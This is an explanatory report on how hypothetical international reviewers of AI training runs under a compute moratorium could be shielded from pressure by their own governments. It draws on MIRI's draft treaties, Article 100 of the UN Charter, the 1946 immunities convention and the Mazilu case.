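# Protecting International AI Reviewers from Pressure by Their Own Governments

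## Who would review an AI training run, and how could their own government press them?

International officials work for bodies that states set up together, such as the United Nations, while remaining citizens of one of those states. Since the League of Nations, governments have accepted rules meant to keep such officials independent of their home countries. The officials promise to take no instructions from any government, and they receive some immunity from courts and police. Article 100 of the UN Charter is the best-known of these rules.

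The rules could have a new use if states agreed to halt or cap the training of the most powerful AI systems. An international board might then have to decide which training runs could still go ahead. Here, a reviewer is a person who makes that judgment, and her home government is the government of the state whose nationality she holds. She would be ruling on training runs that her home government might want very much.

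No such board exists, and no halt is in force. The United States and China reportedly agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The US Treasury secretary said that in November the two presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither step prevents anyone from training AI. However, American lawmakers have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*), and civil society organisations and experts have called for a global moratorium (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*).

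### What a reviewer would judge

A training run is the process of making an AI model by feeding a neural network large amounts of data and adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the output improves. The size of a run is the number of calculations it takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). People write these totals as powers of ten, so 10^24 FLOP is a 1 followed by 24 zeros. Here, a moratorium is an agreed halt on training above a set number of FLOP, and an exemption is permission to train despite the moratorium.

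The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, has published two draft agreements for states to sign. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* ("the book treaty") accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a September 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. The treaty's drafters say they are "not well-versed in international law" and offer the text as an illustration. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* ("the November agreement"; Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes a version that the United States and China would lead.

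Both drafts set the same limits. They prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require review before runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and allow smaller runs without review. For further training of an existing model, the upper limit is lower, at 10^23 FLOP. Both define a training run to include the first long pass over the data as well as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the later stages in which a developer shapes a model's behaviour. They also count operations so that a developer can't reduce the total by using less precise arithmetic.

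An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs at most about 990 trillion operations a second. Both drafts let people keep up to sixteen of them without monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, they would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years.

The ceiling is well below the training compute that leading developers already use. Scher and colleagues estimate 4×10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and 5×10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. MIRI's *Summary* of the November agreement cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10^25 by 2025, starting with GPT-4. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26, including some that advanced the state of the art. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds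 that the company now favours starting regulation of large developers at 10^25.

A FLOP count measures the computation used to train a model, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model is. The November agreement's drafters cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP now would take about a ninth of that in two years. Developers have begun to discuss other measures, including pretraining loss, which gauges how well a model compresses text before any further training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) supports using pretraining loss in research but identifies three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. A reviewer therefore could not rely on a measurement alone. She would have to judge what a model is likely to be able to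 do and whether its stated purpose is the real one. Honest reviewers could disagree, so a biased vote would be hard to tell from a sincere one.

### Who decides in the two drafts

The book treaty creates an International Superintelligence Agency. Before a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP begins, the host state sends the agency the training code and a FLOP estimate, and gives agency staff supervised access to the data. The agency may refuse the run if that access is too poor, and it may ask for more documents. If it does not reply within 30 days, the run is approved. The agency can extend the deadline as often as it likes by giving notice, and a state that finds the delay excessive can appeal to the agency's head or its Executive Council. Article IV, which contains these rules, does not specify which agency official gives the answer.

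For an exemption, the agency's Director-General must deem the activity safe, and the Executive Council must then approve it by a two-thirds vote. The text lists safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology as examples, and an exemption can cover a training run above 10^24. The Council has 15 seats. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council hold five, and a conference of all the treaty's parties, with one vote each, elects the other ten for two-year terms, taking geography into account. If all 15 members vote, an exemption needs ten votes, so six states can block it.

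Under the November agreement, the Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China. A training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs written approval from inspectors representing each country, who must be physically present at the data centre. Either country's inspectors can withhold approval or demand changes, and a lack of response does not count as approval. A separate organ, the Coalition Technical Body, can exempt activities that its Director-General considers safe, but each Council member can veto an exemption.

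In both drafts, the Director-General, who signs the approval, serves a four-year term, renewable once, and the Council can recall the holder early. In the book treaty, appointment and recall require the support of two-thirds of the Council. In the November agreement the Council acts by consensus, so Washington or Beijing alone could presumably deny a Director-General a second term, though neither could dismiss one without the other's agreement. Article III of each draft, which sets up the institutions and this post, contains no oath, no immunity and no ban on instructions from governments. MIRI's drafters left much detail to annexes, and negotiators could add these protections.

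### Four kinds of post

How much hold a government has over a reviewer depends a good deal on the kind of post she occupies.

A permanent member of staff is an international civil servant. The organisation pays her, promotes her and can dismiss her, and she answers to it alone. Her home government has less power over her working life than over other reviewers', but she still holds its passport and may have parents or children living under its laws.

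A seconded official does the same work on loan from a ministry, a national laboratory or perhaps an intelligence service, and has a post there to return to. During the loan she may owe the organisation the same loyalty as her permanent colleagues do, but people in her home government will decide on her next promotion.

An expert on mission works for the UN without joining its staff. She might be a professor who keeps her university post and sits on a UN panel for a few weeks a year. The UN gives such experts a separate legal status for the task. Her ordinary income still comes from her regular employer, which in many countries is the state.

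An open representative of a state is there to speak for it. The inspectors in the November agreement are of this kind, and so are the delegates on both Executive Councils. When the capital tells such a person how to vote, that is an instruction in the ordinary course of work, and nobody is deceived about whose view it is. (Openly national inspectors have their defenders.)

Real institutions mix these roles, and so do MIRI's drafts. In the If Anyone Builds It treaty, each state sends a representative to the Research Controls division, which interprets and can redraw the boundary between permitted and forbidden research. That division is part of the agency's secretariat, where one would expect independent civil servants, so a representative could reasonably be unsure whether she works for her government or for the agency.

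A real board would probably have to rely on staff on loan and part-time experts, because qualified people are scarce. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research their agreement would restrict. An annotation to the book treaty cites David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, who said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a very large computing budget to develop a frontier model. Few reviewers would need to be that good, but many of the people able to judge a large run live in the handful of countries that want to carry one out, and they will want to work there again.

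### The reviewer from State A

The rest of this report uses one hypothetical case. An international board of nine people rules on exemptions from a moratorium on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. State A asks the board to allow a run of 3×10^25 FLOP to train what it describes as a model for medical research. One board member is a national of State A. She serves as an individual, not as its delegate, and her four-year term is renewable once. Some days before the vote, an official from State A asks her to support the request.

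The run is thirty times the limit. Ten thousand H100s working at half their top speed would finish it in about ten weeks, and at the 2025 price those chips would cost a little over $300 million. The run is also well within the range of the models that leading companies were building in 2026, so the result might be useful for much besides medicine, and State A's rivals will suspect this.

Even one vote in nine can be worth a government's effort to influence. Suppose that five votes carry a decision and that each of the other eight members is equally likely to vote either way. They will split four to four in 70 cases out of 256, or about 27% of the time, and the reviewer from State A will then decide the matter. Under the book treaty's two-thirds rule, the board would need six votes, and hers would be decisive about 22% of the time. Real members do not vote at random, and her vote would hardly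 matter on a lopsided board. But if the board were divided, State A would have good reason to press her.

### The means of pressure, and the traces they leave

The official has a number of tools, some of which are favours.

| Means | What State A might do | What record remains |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Ring her and ask for a yes | None, unless someone writes it down |
| Nomination and renewal | Hint that it will not back her for a second term | The outcome is visible, the reason seldom |
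| Pay | Offer to top up her salary, or stop doing so | Bank records, which the board may never see |
| A career at home | Promise her a directorship, or fill her old post | A notice of appointment, with no mention of the vote |
| Passport and family | Hold up her passport; end her husband's state contract | A refusal leaves a document, a delay may not |
| Prosecution | Charge her under secrecy or tax law | A court file, often public |
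| Financial sanctions | Freeze her accounts and forbid banks to serve her | Usually a published order with her name in it |

Prosecution and sanctions are the most severe of these pressures and the easiest to document, but a record of the act doesn't establish the motive. A government that charges a reviewer with leaking secrets will say that she leaked them, and sometimes she will have. Governments usually impose sanctions on foreigners, so the reviewer from State A may have more to fear from sanctions by State B, which wants the run refused. Some governments can also freeze their own citizens' assets.

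Lighter forms of pressure leave much less evidence. A government rarely has to explain why it nominated someone else. A ministry can pass over a returning official for promotion and truthfully say that the other candidate was good. The book treaty's whistleblower article forbids reprisals including dismissal, blacklisting and visa cancellation, but a person who never gets the next job would have trouble proving that any of them had happened to her.

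Approval procedures also affect what a government has to ask for. Under the 30-day rule in the book treaty, an official who wants a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to proceed could simply ask a reviewer to be slow. If her colleagues fail to notice, the run goes ahead without a decision in her name. The November agreement uses written approvals, so everyone can see who signed, including the signatory's own government, which then knows whom to thank or blame.

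This limits how far any history of pressure on international officials can be trusted. The known cases will lean towards arrests, public denunciations and sanctions, because those produce documents, while private warnings and missed promotions will mostly be absent. Some pressure requires no act at all. If the reviewer from State A has seen a predecessor lose her place after voting against the government, she may work out what is expected of her before anyone contacts her.

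## What do Article 100 and the oath of independence require?

When the official from State A asks the reviewer for her vote, he is doing what Article 100 of the United Nations Charter was meant to prevent. Under paragraph 1, the Secretary-General and the staff may not "seek or receive instructions" from any government or other outside authority in performing their duties, and they must avoid any action that might reflect on their position as officials responsible only to the organisation. Paragraph 2 commits each member state to respect the "exclusively international character" of the officials' responsibilities and not to seek to influence them.

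The two duties don't quite match. Officials must refuse instructions, while states must refrain from influence, which is a much wider idea. A hint about a second term is hardly an instruction, but it is an attempt to influence, and the attempt counts even if it fails. If the board belonged to the UN, then, State A would be in breach as soon as its official tried. The reviewer would not be, provided she did nothing about it. (On a strict reading of "receive", anyone who picks up the telephone is in trouble. The declaration that UN staff now sign has "accept" instead, which makes more sense.)

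Governments can still argue their case, including in private. In his Oxford lecture *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact*, Hammarskjöld (1961), then UN Secretary-General, counted confidential talks with governments' missions among the ordinary aids to his judgement. State A may therefore send the board a long defence of its training run, and presumably may also explain it in private conversation, but it may not try to influence one member's vote through her nationality, career or family. Many approaches will fall between these, and Article 100 contains no test for deciding which are allowed.

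### From national secretaries to the Charter

In 1919 few people assumed that officials of this kind could exist. Sir Maurice Hankey, a senior British official whom the Allied Powers had offered the post of Secretary-General of the League of Nations, drew up a plan for nine national secretaries, each with a national staff, who would take turns as secretary to the League's Council. *The international civil service* (Tavadian, 2024), a doctoral thesis by a lawyer who has worked for both the UN and NATO, describes the idea behind such schemes, which was that each government would pay its own delegation and hold it to account, while the Secretary-General would only coordinate.

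The job went to another British official, Sir Eric Drummond, who had practical reasons for wanting a staff of many nationalities answerable only to the Secretary-General. International conferences had suffered from poor preparation, and he thought governments would get further if impartial people first set out the facts and the points already agreed. He also wanted decisions carried out without national bias by people who served all the members. The wartime committees that coordinated Allied supplies were a recent model for this.

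The League's founding treaty, the Covenant, did not settle these questions. It provided for "such secretaries and staff as may be required" and made their appointment subject to the Council's approval. A 1920 report by Arthur Balfour, the British member of the Council, set out the principle that members of the Secretariat, once appointed, were no longer servants of their own countries and became for the time being "the servants only of the League of Nations". A further report in 1921 warned against recruiting mainly from national civil services, because such recruits might keep thinking about promotion at home and lean towards their own country's view. The warning would apply almost unchanged to a reviewer on loan from a national laboratory.

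In 1922 the League's staff rules turned Balfour's principle into a duty. Officials were responsible to the Secretary-General alone and could not seek or receive instructions from anyone else. Ten years later the League added an oath of independence, a signed promise to act "with the interests of the League alone in view". Gram-Skjoldager, in *From the League of Nations to the United Nations*, attributes the timing to German and Italian officials, who had begun to take directions from their foreign ministries and leak information to Berlin and Rome. A separate new rule dealt with the Secretary-General's own loyalty, and Tavadian infers from it that Drummond had doubts about his successor. The rule did not stop that successor, Joseph Avenol, from expelling the League's British officials in June 1940 and privately pledging his allegiance to Marshal Pétain, who had just taken power in a defeated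 France.

The League's rules had bound only its staff. At the San Francisco conference of 1945, delegates moved the ban on instructions into the UN Charter and added the promise by states not to influence staff, with German and Italian behaviour in mind. Accounts differ on who proposed the article. Hammarskjöld credits the four powers that sponsored the conference (China, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States), while Tavadian credits Canada, New Zealand and Uruguay. Both say the conference adopted it unanimously, which means the Soviet Union voted for the principle that its leader attacked fifteen years later.

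A Preparatory Commission then met in London to turn the Charter into a working organisation. One delegation proposed that the UN should need the consent of a candidate's own government before appointing her. It argued that governments would have more confidence in staff they had approved, and that the officials would be fully international once in post. The great majority of states refused because they thought a right of approval would let governments indirectly put political pressure on the Secretary-General.

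The League's experience suggests that a formal veto matters less than it seems to. The Council rarely used its power over appointments, as Gram-Skjoldager notes, but from the late 1920s governments pressed the Secretary-General to hire diplomats they considered reliable. Under the UN Charter, the Secretary-General appoints the staff within regulations set by the General Assembly, where every member state has a vote. Delegates at San Francisco rejected a three-year term for the Secretary-General because they feared that so short a term might impair his independence. The reviewer from State A has a four-year term, and if she needs her government's backing to be renewed, State A has much of the leverage that the majority in London declined to give governments.

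### What officials and experts promise

The United Nations Preparatory Commission recommended that every official make an oath or declaration when taking up her duties. The UN chose a written declaration. In it, a staff member promises to exercise her functions "in all loyalty, discretion and conscience", to regulate her conduct with only the UN's interests in view, and not to seek or accept instructions about her duties from any government or other outside source. She also promises to respect the staff regulations and rules. Much of the wording comes directly from the League's 1932 text.

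Signing the declaration adds less legally than its solemn tone suggests, because the staff regulations already forbid outside instructions. An official who breaks the declaration commits misconduct, which her employer deals with rather than a criminal court. Having signed, though, she can't claim she didn't know the rule. The signature may also help her refuse, since she can tell the caller from State A that she has signed a declaration forbidding her to do what he asks.

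The commission argued in its report that loyalty to the UN was "in no way incompatible" with attachment to one's own country, because an official served her country's higher interest by serving the organisation. This position is harder to maintain when a government disagrees about what its higher interest is, and State A may well believe that its higher interest is a finished model.

The commission backed the promise with a rule that officials appointed for two years or more had to resign from any other post, public or private. According to Hammarskjöld, it also concluded that people on temporary loan from national administrations, who depended on those administrations for their future, could not be expected to put the international interest fully first. He accepted that seconded officials did valuable work, but thought the UN would come under serious strain if short-term staff made up more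 than about a third of the total. An AI board that borrowed most of its reviewers from ministries and laboratories would be far above that share.

Article 100 covers "the Secretary-General and the staff", which excludes experts on mission. The United Nations' *Regulations Governing the Status, Basic Rights and Duties of Officials* (2002) set rules for them instead. Experts make nearly the same declaration as staff, witnessed by the Secretary-General or a representative. They may not take any honour, gift or payment from a government for their UN work. They must keep official information confidential, even after they leave, and disclose their finances if asked. If they or a business they are involved in could profit from their position, they must sell their stake or withdraw from the matter.

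She may, however, keep her regular job if it is compatible with the UN role. A UN body appoints some experts to a task without a contract, so the declaration may be the most important document they sign.

The 2002 regulations give experts the same duty as staff members, but they cannot impose a matching duty on states, and the wording of paragraph 2 of Article 100 covers only the Secretary-General and the staff. The regulations commit the Secretary-General to "seek to ensure" that governments respect experts' rights. The commentary explains that he can't guarantee those rights because governments grant them. Experts do hold immunities under a separate treaty, which close part of this gap in protection.

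### A clause for a body outside the UN

Article 100 covers only the United Nations. A board set up under a separate AI treaty would have its own head, staff and member states, and paragraph 2 would give those states no obligations toward its reviewers. The founders of two bodies that inspect dangerous technology saw the same problem and wrote their own versions, in Article VII.F of the 1956 Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and Article VIII of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention.

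| Text | Who is covered | Whose instructions they must refuse | How the clause describes their position |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations Charter, Article 100 | The Secretary-General and the staff | Any government or other outside authority | International officials responsible only to the organisation |
| IAEA Statute, Article VII.F | The Director General and the staff | Any outside source | Officials of the agency |
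| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article VIII | The Director-General, the inspectors and other staff | Any government or other outside source | International officers responsible only to the conference of member states and the Executive Council |

In all three, states promise in almost the same words to respect the international character of the work and not to seek to influence the people who do it. Some of the small differences in wording would matter to an AI board. A company that phones a reviewer about its own training run is plainly an outside "source", but it is debatable whether it is an "authority". The IAEA clause also forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets that they learn through their work, subject to their responsibilities to the agency. Developers who had to hand over training code would surely insist on something similar. The chemical weapons clause names inspectors, so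 it clearly covers the people at the site. None of the three mentions part-time experts, who might make up most of an AI board.

The experience of existing organisations suggests that an AI treaty should do more than call its reviewers "independent", because organisations differ on what the word requires. Tavadian picked 35 organisations at random and found independence recognised in almost all of their legal texts, along with integrity, loyalty and impartiality. But when he moved from the UN to NATO, he was surprised by how differently the two applied independence. Some organisations see no problem with depending on staff lent by governments, or with accepting money on condition that they hire the donor's nationals; others would consider both improper. Tavadian finds it hard to name any element of independence that all organisations share, apart from a multinational staff under a governing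 body of several states and the ban on taking or giving instructions. A treaty would therefore need to specify who may nominate a reviewer, who pays her and whether her government can recall her.

### What happens when somebody breaks the rule

An official who takes instructions faces discipline. A United Nations survey of practice in the 1980s describes a staff member who circulated an unofficial early draft of a government's proposal to colleagues, without permission and without saying where it came from. The Secretary-General found that he had let himself become a channel for unauthorised communication between a delegation and the Secretariat, and imposed a written censure. He appealed to the UN's administrative tribunal, the internal court that hears staff complaints, which upheld the censure and observed that it was the lightest penalty available and a warning to others. If the reviewer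 from State A gave her eight colleagues a safety analysis written in her capital and let them think it was her own, she would be doing much the same thing.

An expert on mission faces lighter penalties. Under the United Nations rules, whoever appointed her can reprimand her or end the assignment. The commentary acknowledges that the UN may find it hard to enforce confidentiality after she leaves. If she reveals confidential business then, it suggests putting a note on her file so that nobody engages her again.

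The ban also applies to the head of the organisation. Hammarskjöld reports the position that a Secretary-General who dismissed someone on a government's mere suspicion, or on evidence he was not allowed to see, would be receiving instructions. In 1969, UN lawyers applied similar reasoning to films. They advised that if a government demanded the right to censor United Nations material and the organisation complied, this would raise the question of whether Article 100 had been breached.

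The Charter sets no particular penalty for a state that breaks its promise. The Secretary-General can protest, and the General Assembly can pass a resolution, as it did repeatedly in the 1980s when governments were arresting UN officials and interfering with their work. The Assembly could also ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, which is not normally binding. The Assembly may expel a state that persistently violates the Charter's principles, but only if the Security Council recommends it, and a permanent member could veto its own expulsion.

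Officials cannot solve this problem by going to a staff court. In 1987 the International Court reviewed a tribunal judgment about an official on loan from his government who had sought asylum in another country and then failed to get a permanent UN post. He complained, among other things, that a member state might have put pressure on the Secretary-General. According to the United Nations survey, the Court held that the tribunal could not properly have made a finding on that point, even with evidence, because it had no power to judge the conduct of a state.

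Tavadian argues that the official has no remedy of her own because Article 100 places the organisation between her and the member states. The official and the organisation have duties to each other, as do the organisation and its member states, but he thinks it "highly questionable" that any duty to preserve independence runs directly between a state and an official. If national law created such a duty, a government could sue its own citizen in its own courts for breaking it. International law seldom gives individuals rights that they can enforce against a state, and the main exceptions are in human rights and investment. So the reviewer from State A normally can't take her government to court for breaching paragraph 2, and has to report the call to her organisation and hope that it acts.

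Tavadian regards the missing link as a protection, because the organisation stands between the official and her government. He is probably right about duties of independence. But State A can take her to court without relying on those duties, because its tax code and secrecy law apply to her as they do to every other citizen. The protection also depends on the Director-General. One who hopes for State A's support for a second term might choose not to quarrel with it over one telephone call.

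### Can a person with loyalties act neutrally?

Article 100 rests on the assumption that an official can put her nationality aside at work. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, did not believe this was possible. The American columnist Walter Lippmann quoted him as saying that there were neutral countries but "no neutral men". In September 1960, during a bitter dispute over the UN operation in the Congo, Khrushchev had already proposed replacing the Secretary-General with three people, representing the Western states, the socialist states and everyone else. The reasoning was that if officials will inevitably serve some side, it is safer for each camp to be represented openly. The proposal had a serious drawback, since the three would have had to act together and any camp could have blocked the other two.

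The plan failed, but Hammarskjöld said he had also met the outlook behind it among non-communists. Hankey's nine national secretaries and the openly national inspectors in MIRI's November agreement suggest a similar view of human nature.

Hammarskjöld replied in his Oxford lecture of May 1961. He conceded that officials have sympathies, interests and ideals, but asked them to be fully aware of these and keep them from influencing their actions. He pointed out that every judge has the same obligation. At a press conference two weeks later, he said that no man is neutral, but a man of integrity can act neutrally.

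He also distinguished two kinds of neutrality. The League's officials had stayed neutral by keeping out of political controversy, and Drummond never addressed the League's Assembly. A Secretary-General could no longer do this when governments had sent him into the Congo with a vague mandate, because almost any decision would displease somebody, and so would doing nothing. For him, neutrality meant deciding by the organisation's rules, its members' resolutions and the law, without letting any nation's interest influence the decision. A reviewer likewise cannot keep out of controversy when her job is to vote yes or no on a run of 3×10^25 FLOP.

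The lecture was partly self-defence, because Hammarskjöld was then under fierce Soviet attack for bias. Its weakness is that an official has done her duty if she "knows" herself to be free of improper influence, which nobody else can check. Hammarskjöld also had the Charter and a body of resolutions to guide him. A reviewer who must forecast what a model will be able to do will run out of rules sooner, which leaves more room for her sympathies to affect her judgment. But Khrushchev's position has a worse flaw, because it treats a leaning as if it were an order, and his remedy would have let officials block decisions on the basis of their leanings.

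Some officials have duties to their government that come close to an order. Suppose the reviewer from State A once worked in a government laboratory and still holds a security clearance, her state's permission to see classified information. Americans with a clearance, for example, sign a non-disclosure agreement that still binds them after their access ends, and they must report certain continuing contacts with foreigners. If she recognises from her old work that the design of the "medical" model closely resembles a secret military one, she can't tell the other eight members. She could vote no and hide the reason, vote on the file alone and leave her colleagues misled, or stand aside, though a sudden withdrawal may itself give something away. If she has made friends with the member from State B, she may have to report the friendship to her government, and the questions that follow could be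 hard to answer without discussing board business.

Hammarskjöld's argument doesn't cover a reviewer's security clearance. He was talking about sympathies, which a person can notice and correct for, whereas a clearance is a promise to a government, backed by penalties, and self-awareness doesn't remove it. The comparison with judges also fails, because a judge who had signed a secrecy agreement with one of the parties would normally have to give up the case. Khrushchev's three-headed arrangement would not reveal the secret either, though he might say that the example proves his point. It would only let the others know whose secrets she was likely to be keeping, so that they could treat her silence with suspicion. That would be of some use, but the board would have to stop treating her opinion as her own.

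Joining a party because one agrees with it is different from promising to obey it. The United Nations rules for experts leave political convictions "inviolable" as long as they do not adversely affect official work, and a reviewer who joins a party out of agreement is the kind of person with ideals whom Hammarskjöld was defending. But some parties also demand obedience. People who join the Communist Party of China swear to carry out the Party's decisions and guard its secrets. If State A's ruling party required such an oath and decided that the training run should go ahead, its decision would put much the same pressure on a reviewer who was a member as an order from a ministry. Her declaration to the board, if it followed the UN's wording, would forbid her to accept the party's instruction, since a party is an outside "source". She could not keep both promises, and neither Article 100 nor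 the declaration obliges the party to release her from its oath.

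## Do immunities protect a reviewer against their own state?

If the reviewer from State A votes no and the police come to her door, her oath won't stop them. Article 105 of the Charter deals with police and courts. It gives the UN the privileges and immunities it needs for its purposes in every member state, and gives UN officials those they need to do their work independently. The article leaves the details to later treaties. The main one is the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations (1946), which the General Assembly adopted that February and 124 states had joined by 1989.

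Like Article 100, the 1946 Convention covers only the UN. Suppose State A and the other founders have copied the 1946 rules, and the board's Director-General has the powers the Convention gives the UN Secretary-General.

### What the Convention grants

Section 18 makes staff immune from legal process, such as lawsuits and prosecutions, for what they say, write and do in their official capacity. This functional immunity does not cover private acts, so State A may try a staff member for drunk driving but not for her vote. Section 18 also exempts UN salaries from tax and staff from military service.

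A diplomat's immunity also covers most private acts. Stoyanova (2024), in *Whistleblowers of the United Nations*, describes it as near-full, meaning the host country may not detain or prosecute a diplomat unless the sending country waives immunity. Section 19 of the 1946 Convention gives the same protection to the Secretary-General, the Assistant Secretaries-General, and their spouses and minor children.

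Diplomatic immunity would protect a top official less at home than abroad. Under the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, a diplomat remains subject to the courts of the country that sent him. If he is a national of the host country, he is normally immune only for official acts. Since Section 19 grants diplomatic immunity "in accordance with international law", State A could argue that a Director-General who is its own citizen is also immune only for official acts.

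Section 22 gives experts on mission immunity from legal process for what they say and do in the course of their mission, and this immunity continues after the mission ends. Their papers are inviolable, so the authorities may not search or seize them, and the experts may write to the UN in code or by sealed bag. They also have immunity from arrest and detention, which Section 18 does not separately grant to ordinary staff, so a part-time expert formally has better protection from the police than a permanent official.

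| Post | Immunity from arrest | Immunity from courts | Who can waive it | Effect against her own state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff official | Only where the arrest is over official acts | Official words and acts | The Secretary-General | Yes, unless a valid reservation removes it |
| Secretary-General or Assistant Secretary-General | A diplomat's | A diplomat's | The Security Council for the Secretary-General, who decides for the assistants | Probably for official acts only |
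| Expert on mission | Yes, during the mission | Words and acts for the mission | The Secretary-General | Yes, unless a valid reservation removes it |
| Representative of a state | Yes, while on duty | Official words and acts | Her own government | None |

Section 15 excludes state representatives from protection at home, so the openly national inspectors in MIRI's November agreement would have none.

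### Who can invoke or waive immunity

The immunity belongs to the organisation, though the reviewer benefits from it. Tavadian's point about Article 100 applies here too. If State A violates the immunity, the reviewer has to report it to the organisation, which then takes it up with the government.

Under Sections 20 and 23, the Secretary-General has "the right and the duty" to waive immunity when he believes that the immunity would impede justice and that waiving it would not harm the UN's interests. The reviewer has no say in this, so State A would gain nothing by bullying her into renouncing her immunity. But a Director-General who wants State A's support could waive it too readily.

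Section 29 obliges the UN to provide another way to settle disputes involving immune officials. A developer that thought a reviewer had slandered it could therefore expect some kind of hearing, though not in its own country's courts.

Under Section 30, if the UN and a member state disagree about the Convention itself, the UN asks the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, which both sides must accept as decisive. Ordinary advisory opinions are not binding, and this difference mattered a good deal to Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian lawyer.

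### Romania and Dumitru Mazilu

In March 1984, the UN Commission on Human Rights elected Mazilu, whom Romania had nominated, to a sub-commission of experts who served as individuals. The next year, the sub-commission asked him for a report on human rights and young people. The International Court of Justice's *Applicability of Article VI, Section 22, of the Convention* (1989) describes what followed, often giving two conflicting accounts.

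When the sub-commission met in August 1987, neither Mazilu nor his report appeared. Romania's diplomats wrote that he had suffered a heart attack, and a telegram signed "D. Mazilu" said much the same. But in letters that reached the UN that winter, Mazilu said he had not received its messages. He wrote that he had been in hospital twice but was willing to come to Geneva, and that the authorities would not give him a travel permit and had forced him to retire from his government posts. He later wrote that a special commission from the foreign ministry had asked him in February 1988 to give up the report voluntarily, and that he had refused.

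In *First person*, an account he wrote later, Mazilu says the trouble began when he decided to include abuses in Romania. He says the authorities detained him in May 1987 and that he had not fallen ill.

Mazilu's term on the sub-commission expired at the end of 1987, and Romania nominated another of its nationals, Ion Diaconu, for the next one. Diaconu soon offered to write the report himself. According to the *Written Statement of the Government of the United States of America* (1989), he wrote one, but the UN Secretariat refused to circulate it. UN officials considered the assignment still Mazilu's unless the sub-commission or a body above it decided otherwise.

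In August 1988 the sub-commission cabled Mazilu a special invitation, which never reached him, and the UN's office in Bucharest could not find him. Romania refused to allow a visit on the grounds that this was an internal matter between a citizen and his own government. In a letter that month, which the United States government quotes, Mazilu asked his colleagues to tell Bucharest that writing a UN report was "in no case a political crime" and to ask for an end to "police terror" against his family.

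Mazilu finished the report and got it out to Geneva in instalments. In July 1989 the UN circulated *Report on human rights and youth* (Mazilu, 1989), which included a 19-page addendum on Romania. The Romanian government replied that since his illness he no longer had the intellectual capacity for such work.

By then the UN had gone to the Court. Romania had made a reservation to Section 30 when it joined the Convention, so the UN's Economic and Social Council relied instead on its general power under the Charter to ask for legal advice. It asked only whether Section 22 applied to Mazilu, not what he could claim under it or whether Romania had broken it. The Court held that it did not need Romania's consent to advise the UN. But the answer would not be binding, because the request did not come under Section 30.

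Romania argued that the Convention did not treat occasional rapporteurs as experts on mission. It added that even if the Convention did, an expert's privileges began only when he set out on a journey, and that in his own country he was protected only for what he said or wrote for the mission. Romania was mostly arguing for keeping the rapporteur in the country, but the point about protection at home conceded a lot. Even under Nicolae Ceaușescu, Romania accepted that an expert might be immune there for his official words.

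The Court rejected these arguments unanimously on 15 December 1989. It reasoned that the task is what makes someone an expert on mission, so pay, contract and length of service don't matter. The word "mission" once implied a journey but had long since come to mean any task, including one done at home. His retirement on medical grounds did not end the mission, because the decision whether to keep him was the UN's.

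The Court compared the parts of the Convention to decide whether an expert's immunities apply against the expert's own state. Section 15 removes a state representative's protection against her own government. The articles on officials and experts contain no such rule. The Court thought the reason was obvious, since their immunities exist to secure their independence, which every state must respect, including the state of nationality. Several governments had also made reservations about their own nationals, which would have been unnecessary if the Convention gave those nationals no protection at home. Section 22 therefore applies against an expert's own state unless that state has validly made a reservation to it.

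The opinion came too late to test whether Romania would comply. According to a United Nations (1990) chronology of the revolution, Ceaușescu fled a crowd on 22 December, a week after the opinion, and the new leadership announced the release of all political prisoners the next day. The secret police had moved Mazilu, his wife and his son to a prison on the night of the 21st, and the fall of the regime freed them. By his own account, the authorities had been refusing him permission to travel since May 1986, so it took more than three and a half years to get a clear legal answer, whereas the board would vote on State A's training run within days of the official's call.

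### Reservations about a state's own nationals

The Court listed six countries with reservations to the article on officials: Canada, Laos, Nepal, Thailand, Turkey and the United States. Mexico and the United States had reservations to the article on experts. The American reservations, at least, are less serious than the list suggests. When the United States joined in 1970, it denied its own nationals and permanent residents the exemptions from tax on UN salaries and from military service. It also kept the power to remove foreigners who abuse their residence through activities outside their official duties, which is the part that affects experts. Neither reservation removes immunity for official words and acts, so an American reviewer could still invoke the Convention, through her organisation, if the United States prosecuted her for a vote.

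The tax reservation may still give a government leverage over its nationals. If a reviewer must declare her UN salary every year, the authorities have a routine reason to examine her finances, and they could use an audit to pressure her without mentioning her work.

In 1989, the United States argued that Romania had to let Mazilu communicate with the UN and travel to Geneva. But it added that a state might sometimes be justified in exercising jurisdiction over its own nationals even if this restricted their work as UN experts. It urged the Court not to decide where the limit lay, and the Court left that question open.

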